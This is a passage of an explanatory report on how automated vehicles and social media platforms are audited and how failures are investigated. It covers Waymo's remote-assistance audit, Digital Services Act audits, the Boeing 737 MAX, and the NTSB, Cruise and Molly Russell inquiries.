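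TÜV SÜD concluded that both programmes met the criteria, but most of the criteria came from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). An announcement by the self-driving truck company Torc lists Waymo among the group's members. SAE Update (2024) reports that the AVSC publishes a best practice only if every member agrees, so any member can block a requirement that it would fail. The safety case audit also used ISO 15026-2, an international standard on how to set out such a case, which a company can meet without reaching any particular level of safety.

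The next month, Waymo's agents fell behind during the San Francisco blackout, and in January 2026 an agent wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus. The auditors had checked whether Waymo's policies and practices followed a document on remote assistance, and these incidents don't show that they made a mistake. A well-trained agent can still answer a question wrongly, and a team large enough for an ordinary day can be too small for a blackout. To prove the audit wrong, someone would have to show that Waymo was already failing to meet one of the criteria when the auditors approved it.

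The failures do show how little the approval covered. Waymo's account does not mention testing with hundreds of requests at once or measuring how often agents give wrong answers. An earlier audit, in which TÜV SÜD confirmed in 2024 that Waymo's programme for first responders followed industry guidelines, had a similar limit. Waymo had trained more than 15,000 police officers, firefighters and medical staff (Waymo, 2024), but a year later San Francisco's dispatchers were waiting on hold.

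Auditors could test remote assistants directly by asking them questions with known answers about pictures of school buses. About 300 correct answers in a row would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, by the same formula used for accident-free miles. Auditors could also send a few hundred simulated requests at once and time the replies. The industry's criteria are becoming more detailed. In August, nine months after the audit, AVSC (2026) published guidance on remote assistants' training, qualification and human factors.

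### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's audits of very large platforms have a firmer legal basis. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that the strictest rules cover services that 10% of the EU population use each month. In August 2026, the European Commission extended these rules to ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit.

The audit works as follows:

1. The platform chooses an auditor and pays for the audit, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) notes.
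2. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions.
3. For each legal obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.
4. If an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes.
5. The platform has a month to say what it will do about the recommendations. It may reject them if it gives reasons.
6. The platform sends the reports to the authorities and later publishes them, without confidential material.

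The law includes some protections. An auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and an auditor cannot sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit. An auditor must also stop auditing the same platform after ten consecutive years, but the platform can replace it much sooner.

Here are the opinions on individual obligations in the first two rounds, from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026):

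| Opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, calls this a steady improvement. Platforms probably did improve, since many had only just set up their procedures in the first year. But these percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If one auditor gives a negative opinion and the next year's auditor declines to give an opinion, the share of negative opinions falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

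The counts are also a poor guide to danger. In 2025, Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions, while Stripchat, a pornography site, had only positive ones, yet few people would consider Wikipedia the greater risk to children. The figures reflect how many legally required procedures different auditors judged each service to have in place.

A platform can replace an auditor that criticizes it, as X did. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round of audits to give negative opinions on compliance with the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system influenced those risks. X said that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. X then refused to carry out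 FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the second round.

BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold many opinions while the Commission is investigating the same obligation, because the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. This is a reasonable concern, and X could also have had ordinary reasons to change firms, which other EU audit rules sometimes require. But the advice leads auditors to withhold opinions on duties where regulators already suspect a problem. In the first round, auditors also withheld opinions on these duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

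### What the platform auditors checked

The systemic risk duties are the part of the Digital Services Act closest to an assessment of the whole system. According to Albert, the auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard, and few asked whether the safeguards worked. An auditor could therefore approve a document about repeated videos without looking at any feeds.

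*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok assessed narrower duties. Platforms must not show minors advertising based on profiling, so the auditors had to assess whether the platforms knew with "reasonable certainty" which users were minors. YouTube's auditors reported that they had validated its sorting of minors and adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures. Meta's auditors accepted the age that users state, so a 12-year-old who claims to be 20 would count as an adult.

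On another duty, TikTok's auditors at KPMG were more candid, saying they could not obtain enough evidence that the options for changing the feed had worked throughout the year because the recommender systems kept changing. KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If companies prefer good results, auditors benefit from claiming more certainty than they have. Solarova and colleagues could see only the public versions of four reports, so the confidential parts may contain better evidence.

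One recommendation is for auditors to create simulated users and observe what the platform shows them. To check the rule on advertising to minors, an auditor could run matched accounts that differ only in age and interests, and compare the ads they receive. This resembles the tests of Instagram's teen safety features, and auditors could repeat it after an update instead of once a year. The method is limited because a simulated teenager cannot report distress or lost sleep.

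The 2026 reports started to appear in late November. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection with the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which few did a year earlier. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification for the whole site, arguing that it would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Only a regulator or a court can force a company to act on an auditor's findings.

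The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice of 3 December, shows that that power is valuable but slow. The Commission believes that Meta failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged over four yearly assessments. The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024, more than two and a half years before this finding. Meta can still contest the finding.

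### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators have had to approve airliners before use for decades, and airliners are extremely safe. The 737 MAX is a useful example of what can go wrong even in a strong regulatory system. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. In response, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

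The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can use it, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had eventually delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX. In a 2016 survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the Boeing employees in this role who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

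Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing relied partly on evidence from the subsystem's record in a military tanker, the KC-46. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, so a single false reading was much less likely to activate it.

Late in development, Boeing also changed the MCAS software so that it could operate at low speeds and move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. FAA officials who were deciding what pilots needed to know had not learned of the change, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Even an impartial reviewer who had not been told of the change would have assessed the earlier version. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the change.

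According to Dobbe's summary, the US House of Representatives blamed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on competition with Airbus, faulty assumptions about pilots, concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. Any similar problem could undermine an audit of a robotaxi company or a social media platform.

Regulators' decisions also need to be examined by someone else. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the problem. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft but let them keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened three months later.

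In 2020, Congress tightened the rules by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Congress still let the FAA delegate work to these employees. The agency could not easily replace thousands of specialists, and people who work on an aircraft often understand it best.

### Approval before use or recall afterwards

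American cars are regulated differently from aircraft. Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they don't need approval from NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, before selling a model. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

The federal standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal. The next day, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the cars complied with federal rules, according to the Associated Press report *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (NOTUS, 2026). The investigation's scope was limited because there is no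 federal driving test for software.

Under an approval system, the authority would have settled the question of the Cybercab's missing equipment before the first ride. But whether a Cybercab meets or breaks equipment standards doesn't establish how well it drives. Earlier approval would help with bad driving only if it covered driving and the rest of the service.

The recall model lets useful products reach people sooner and can work quickly, but it exposes people to faults until they are fixed. Waymo's fleet drove well over 10 million miles with software that could send a car past a stopped school bus before the company had corrected it everywhere. Approval of the original service would not have prevented this, because a later update introduced the fault. A regulator would have had to review that update, and services like this change too often for a full review each time. One sensible combination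 is to require approval for new services and major changes, and to use monitoring and recalls for the rest.

California already requires some approvals for self-driving cars. According to a filing by Waymo, the state's utilities commission admitted the company to four successive programmes, in July 2019, February 2022, November 2022 and August 2023. Over that period, Waymo moved from rides with a safety driver to paid rides without one. Other states have far lighter rules, so the same car can face different scrutiny in different states.

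Several governments are revising their systems:

- **Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires government authorisation for self-driving vehicles and makes a company legally responsible for how each one drives. The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver. The Act depends on detailed regulations, and in June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for full implementation. It planned pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.
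- **United Nations.** The existing regulation on automated driving, number 157, covers only lane keeping on roads such as motorways. Negotiators prepared a much broader one for a vote in June 2026. Their draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, physical tests and reports from vehicles in service. They wrote parallel versions for countries that approve vehicles and countries that rely on self-certification.
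- **United States.** Federal law lets NHTSA exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer from equipment standards. As drafted in early 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill, would raise the limit to 90,000 and require companies to prepare a safety case.

A law that requires a safety case must also specify who reviews it. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) recommends that regulators ask whether competent, independent auditors have approved the case before a service starts. A company could then lose its permit if the audit is negative. Koopman argues that such a rule also improves incentives within the company, since managers who want to launch on time have to help the assessment succeed.

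### Can oversight cost lives?

If automated cars are safer than human drivers, delaying their release leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long run, the early release saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, and in some it saved more than half a million.

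Suppose human drivers would cause 4,000 deaths a year on trips that automated cars could take over. If the cars start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve steadily to 90% safer over ten years, they would prevent about half of those deaths, or 20,000 over the decade. A country that waits ten years for the better cars would prevent none of them. It may have to wait even longer if the cars improve mainly by driving on real roads.

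The argument is strong, but it assumes that the cars are already safer at release. If they turn out to be 10% more dangerous, releasing them early causes 400 additional deaths in the first year. Somebody has to find out whether the cars are safer, which is difficult for a new company whose cars have driven few miles.

Waymo has much better evidence. By its own estimate, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. A review that postponed 10 million miles of driving would therefore lead to about 31 more injury crashes. If the review had a 5% chance of discovering a fault that would cause 200 injury crashes, it would prevent 10 on average and do more harm than good. If the fault would cause 1,000, the review would prevent 50 on average and be worth the delay.

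A long general review of a service with a good record is hard to justify, but a short review of a serious, specific hazard is easier to justify. Skipping scrutiny can also cause delay, as when regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months after its second crash.

### Do audits become a ritual?

Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can start to treat risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk, and they give some audits and documentation of AI models as examples. Critics of the Digital Services Act have found signs of this. ECNL reviewed three years of platforms' risk assessments and concluded in *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) that the assessments were unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their present form.

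The objection is right about many audits so far, but it is less convincing as an argument against auditing itself, because the weaknesses have known remedies. Regulators could assign auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and pay them from a levy. They could also repeat some tests themselves and stop companies from replacing an auditor without explanation. Auditors could publish their methods and error rates. These changes would not make every audit good, but they would make it harder for a company to pass with documents alone.

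Even a procedural audit has some use because it makes a platform write down what it considers a risk, which regulators and journalists can compare with later events. The Commission relied on these records when it noted that the risk of scam advertisements had hardly changed in four yearly reports.

### Do regulators know enough?

Companies understand their own systems better than any official does, and they can pay more for specialists. The 737 MAX shows the danger of a regulator relying on a company's experts without having enough of its own. A regulator needs people who can tell when a description of a system is out of date or when evidence comes from a different design than the one under review.

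A regulator that lacks the company's expertise in some field can bring in outside experts, as the European Commission did to examine TikTok's feed. Many questions about a whole system are also less technical than questions about a model. An official can ask, without understanding neural networks, how long emergency dispatchers wait on hold when they call the company or how many of its agents work at night. Fire departments and schools often have knowledge useful for this kind of oversight that software companies lack.

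Limited expertise still makes it hard for outside inspectors to find subtle faults. An inspector probably would not have foreseen how Waymo's new predictions would affect the older feature for giving way. For faults like that, a regulator may do better to require the company to run certain tests, and then check the results, than to search the code.

### Can companies protect their secrets?

Companies argue that disclosure helps competitors and people who want to abuse their systems. If a platform published every signal its spam filter uses, spammers would adapt. But much of the information outsiders want is less sensitive. For example, how long a robotaxi blocked a street reveals little about how its software works.

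Some data are visible to everyone but hard to collect in bulk. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission suspects both companies of giving researchers too little access to public data, such as the number of likes and comments on a post. Companies have a weak case for keeping these numbers secret, since any user can already see them.

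Regulators can be too secretive as well. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined the Commission's refusal to release a platform's risk assessment. The Commission had applied a general presumption of secrecy without considering the document individually. The Ombudsman took the preliminary view that this was maladministration. The Commission replied that it needed the presumption partly to protect the independent audit of the platform.

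A regulator could see a company's complete records, an auditor could see them under a duty of confidentiality, and the public could see totals, test methods and any recommendation that the company rejected. In the case of the San Francisco blackout, the public would have learned how long the self-driving cars stood still, but not why the software stopped them.

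## Reviews after a failure

Finding out why Waymo's cars stopped in the San Francisco blackout requires a failure review, a structured inquiry into all the conditions that made a failure possible. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts these reviews for transport. Social media platforms have no such investigator, so coroners and juries have done part of the work.

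### How the NTSB investigates

The steps in NTSB's *The Investigative Process* often overlap, but a typical investigation of a self-driving car goes like this:

1. The NTSB decides to investigate, usually straight after an accident.
2. Investigators go to the scene, secure recordings and records, and interview people.
3. The NTSB names parties, which are organisations with knowledge it needs, such as the manufacturer.
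4. It publishes preliminary facts without giving a cause.
5. Staff analyse the evidence and draft a report. In major cases, the Board's five members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations.
6. Staff keep in touch with everyone who received a recommendation and track what they do.

Preliminary reports can be detailed. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had hurried into the road between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) appeared 39 days later and gave the car's speed (17 mph), the weather and everyone's positions, but did not assess whether the car should have slowed down earlier. The Austin school bus investigation is also at the preliminary stage.

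The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it depends on the parties to an investigation for technical help. This creates a conflict of interest, because a manufacturer may be helping to investigate its own product. The NTSB's *The Party System* lists some safeguards. Lawyers cannot take part, and the parties check the facts but do not help with the analysis or write the report. They can propose their own conclusions, which the NTSB makes public. The NTSB can also remove a party, as it did with Tesla in 2018 after the company published information about a crash still under investigation. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a review of the NTSB's aviation work, concluded that the arrangement works well in most cases but that these conflicts could still damage an investigation, or appear to.

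The NTSB investigates accidents without deciding who is to blame. US law bars people from using its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and the police or the FBI take the lead if an accident turns out to be a crime. Keeping the investigation separate from blame makes it easier to find out what happened, because an engineer who expects a lawsuit has a reason to say as little as possible.

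Congress also separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974, because a regulator's own decisions may have contributed to an accident. As Airways notes, the NTSB cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. The department must reply within 90 days to any it receives, but it can refuse them if it gives reasons. Good recommendations may therefore not be adopted, but if the NTSB could give orders, it would sometimes have to investigate the effects of its own orders.

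### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software and an operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, and a high level of methamphetamine in her blood may have affected her judgment. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

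| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
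| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects as she walked steadily across the road, and most of these seemed to be standing still because working out a direction takes at least two positions. The software could predict that somebody would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had tracked that person continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

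At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, because avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. It then delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

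Braking earlier could have helped even if the car had not stopped in time. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with the quicker build-up of braking force that Uber later allowed, it would have hit the pedestrian at a little over 20 mph. Police calculated that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car, which takes about half a second.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their software was driving. The Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so the two might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize between conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph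 in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research group tested a real Volvo with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed down significantly.

With the Volvo's system off and Uber's brakes restricted, the operator was the main protection. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

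The operator was only partly to blame. People are very poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and she had completed the same route 73 times. Uber originally put two people in each car but had removed the second about five months before the crash. A camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, usually after somebody had reported a problem, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

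Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or submit any information before testing a car with an operator inside.

### What a review of the software would have missed

Suppose Uber had asked a team to review only the software that detects and tracks other road users. The team would probably have noticed the changing classifications and the discarded positions. It would have had no reason to look at most of what the NTSB found:

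| Part of the service | At the time of the crash | By the time of the NTSB's report |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and prediction | Discarded earlier positions and did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Keeps the positions and allows for such crossings |
| Uber's emergency braking | Waited a second and did not brake hard just to soften a crash | Brakes at once, even if it can only soften a crash |
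| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On, because Uber moved its own radars to another frequency |
| Supervision | One operator, whose recordings managers rarely checked | Two operators, with an alert if the driver looks away |
| Management | No safety division or formal safety plan | Separate safety department and a plan for managing risk |
| State oversight | No application needed | No change |

Fixing only the first row of the table, as the narrow review would, was enough to prevent this crash in Uber's simulation. In that simulation, which used Uber's later software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But experimental software will make other mistakes, and the factors in the remaining rows determine whether somebody dies when it does. None of the NTSB's six recommendations concerned the detection software. The agency asked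 Uber to finish building its safety management system, and asked federal and state authorities to start reviewing companies' test plans.

The recommendations had mixed results. Uber had already made many changes, but it expected to need until 2024 to complete its safety management system. In December 2020, it agreed to sell its self-driving unit. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to evaluate companies' safety assessments and make submitting them mandatory rather than voluntary. NHTSA replied formally in March 2020 (NHTSA, 2020). Six years later, a federal requirement for a safety case was still only a proposal in the SELF DRIVE Act.

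### Macrae's five sources of risk

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, studied the Uber crash again to find out what kinds of risk such systems share. He coded 48 official reports, company documents and detailed news stories, grouped the problems they described, and arrived at five sources of risk. The examples here come from the same crash, and some would fit under more than one heading:

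- **Structural:** the Volvo's braking and Uber's software interfered with each other, so Uber switched one off.
- **Organisational:** Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests.
- **Technological:** the software lost track of Herzberg's movement when her classification changed.
- **Epistemic**, meaning related to what people know: managers had recordings of the operators but seldom learned from them.
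- **Cultural:** some operators reportedly felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible, and staff could not halt testing over a safety concern.

Only one of the five sources of risk that Macrae identifies is mainly about technology. Macrae also argues that automation moves human fallibility to new places instead of removing it. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, for example, the person who would have driven the car supervised it instead, and other people had decided when its software could brake.

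The five headings come from a single crash, so they cannot show how common each source of risk is. Uber was also an unusually weak organisation in several respects. Investigators can still use the headings as a checklist, since if they find problems under only one, they may not have looked under the others.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless car and fled. The driverless car, which belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

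Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, since a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. It was dangerous here because the software had not detected the person under the car. Engineers who tested the manoeuvre only on a clear road could easily have approved it.

The next day, Cruise briefed several government agencies. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it in the first meetings with NHTSA, the California DMV and the mayor's office. The staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and the staff did not describe what the officials had missed. The city's police, fire and transport departments saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The DMV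 suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

These details come from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired the day after the suspension. Cruise (2024) filed the review with the CPUC. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. They concluded that Cruise had intended to show the agencies everything, but that its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. They were harsher about the company's failings, which included "poor leadership" and an "'us versus them' mentality with regulators" (quoted in Carscoops).

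Quinn Emanuel's review was quick and more critical than one might expect from lawyers paid by the company, but the firm did not interview any regulators, could not establish which video the DMV had seen, and left the safety of the cars to others. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that GM was also the firm's client and that the review contains almost nothing about GM's discussions with Cruise. GM clearly mattered, because Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA only after GM urged it to. An engineering firm analysed the crash itself, but the published version of its analysis is so heavily redacted that even the number of views the car's cameras can capture is blacked out.

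On one point, prosecutors reached a more serious finding than Cruise's own lawyers had. Federal rules required a written report within a day, with details of what happened after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of that report and out of a second one ten days after the crash, although it had sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This does not directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about the meetings, because the criminal charge concerned the written report.

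Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and agreed to three years of conditions, including annual reports on a new compliance programme. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash* (2024) adds that NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million. The CPUC fined it another $112,500. Losing its permit probably hurt Cruise more than the fines did. Nine senior figures left, the company cut about a quarter of its staff, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

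The review and the prosecution produced a detailed account of Cruise's dealings with regulators. They revealed much less about how Cruise managed safety before its crash than the NTSB's Tempe report revealed about Uber.

### The Molly Russell inquest

Nobody investigates deaths linked to social media the way the NTSB investigates crashes. The closest thing in Britain has been a coroner's inquest. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content".

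The inquest looked at what the platforms had shown her. In her last six months, she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 items on Instagram. About 2,100 of these (13%), or roughly 12 a day, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes produced "binge periods" of such material and had selected some of it without her asking. He was therefore judging the sequence of posts and how it reached her, not just whether each post broke a rule.

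An English coroner must establish who died, and how, when and where, but may not decide who is legally liable. Like the NTSB, a coroner can recommend changes but cannot enforce them. Walker wrote to the government and several platforms, suggesting changes for them to consider, including separate services for adults and children. They had to reply within 56 days.

The inquest took almost five years, partly because the companies' records were hard to get. Parliament has since partly fixed this. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, demand information about a dead child's use of a platform to help a coroner, and a 2025 law provides for orders to preserve such data. Coroners can now secure evidence more like crash investigators do, but they still handle one death at a time, usually without permanent staff who understand recommender systems.

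### The 2026 trials

In the United States, much of the evidence has come from lawsuits. Two juries reached verdicts against Meta in March 2026.

New Mexico accused Meta of misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. State investigators had set up accounts on which they posed as children, and recorded what happened. A jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The claim that Meta had created a public nuisance went to a judge instead.

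In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman argued that the design of Instagram and YouTube had made her use them compulsively as a child and harmed her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, said they would appeal, and Meta said it would also appeal the New Mexico verdict.

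The Los Angeles jury saw internal documents that Meta would probably not have published voluntarily. In one, employees estimated that Instagram had about 4 million users under 13 in 2015, although its rules did not allow them. In another, employees argued that Instagram had to attract "tweens" to succeed with teenagers. Such documents can show what a company knew and wanted, but not how much a particular feature harmed a particular person.

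US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the jurors had to set the content aside and focus on features such as infinite scroll. This makes sense as a legal rule, but an investigator would want to examine content and features together. In the invented example of the teenager's feed, the harm comes from both the sad videos and the software that keeps selecting them.

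### Would platforms benefit from a standing investigator?

The three kinds of inquiry differ in what they ask and what they leave behind:

| | NTSB | Coroner in England | US civil trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | An accident or a pattern of incidents | A death that may be unnatural | A lawsuit |
| What is the main question? | What made this possible, and what would prevent it? | Who died, and how, when and where? | Is the company liable? |
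| Who does the technical work? | Permanent staff, with help from the parties | Witnesses and hired experts | Each side's experts |
| What comes out of it? | Probable cause and recommendations | A conclusion and sometimes recommendations | Damages or penalties |
| What happens next? | Staff track each recommendation | Recipients reply | Payment or an appeal |

Plaintiffs can question a company's executives under oath and force it to hand over documents, and a verdict, unlike a recommendation, has financial consequences. But a settlement can end the inquiry before the public learns anything, as may have happened with TikTok and Snap in this case. A jury also does not explain which design change would have prevented the harm.

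A permanent investigator could preserve a feed's records within days, build expertise and compare cases. It could also ask TikTok how the 10% of users without its safeguard fared, without having to prove the company was at fault.

Harm from a social media feed rarely has a single time and place, so the main difficulty is deciding what to investigate. The NTSB is investigating a pattern of illegal passes in Austin in which nobody crashed, and a platform investigator could likewise start from a group of similar cases. The investigator would still need experiments or statistics to show that a different feed would have led to less harm.

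### Hindsight

Once people know how something ended, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Others were told that the British had won but were asked to judge from the other facts alone, and their average was 57%.

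Investigators can also be tempted to see a failure as predictable once it has happened. In a statement attached to the NTSB's Tempe report, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place". An investigator can test such a claim by checking what people knew beforehand. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for it, all of which supports Landsberg's claim. But a manager who looked only at the crash record could have been reassured, because Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

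Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that people in a system generally acted in good faith on the information they had. This is a good starting point for a safety review because it leads investigators to ask why a decision looked reasonable at the time. Investigators should drop the assumption when the evidence suggests otherwise, as it did with Cruise's written report.

### Delay

The NTSB aims to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, and its investigation of the Tempe crash took 20. In that time, a robotaxi company can replace most of its software. A finding about one version of a pedestrian detector may be out of date by the time the NTSB publishes it, though findings about staffing, supervision and state oversight usually stay relevant longer.

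A company can make improvements before the final report on a failure is published. The NTSB's investigators told Uber about problems as they found them, and the company had made its main changes by December 2018, eleven months before the final report. Other companies had to wait longer for the lessons. Quinn Emanuel finished its review of Cruise in three months, but it had a narrower task and the full cooperation of its client. It makes sense for a company to correct urgent problems at once while an independent investigator takes longer over the rest, provided the company preserves the evidence before it changes anything.

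### The search for a single cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. A reader who stops at the probable cause could miss the failures by Uber and the state. The legal response also focused mainly on the operator. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

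Statistics can mislead in the same way. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the engineer Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, criticises the common claim that human drivers cause 94% of crashes. In its report, NHTSA described the driver's error as the last event in a chain and warned readers not to treat it as the cause. RAND has recommended that the NTSB give a broader account of causes than it traditionally has.

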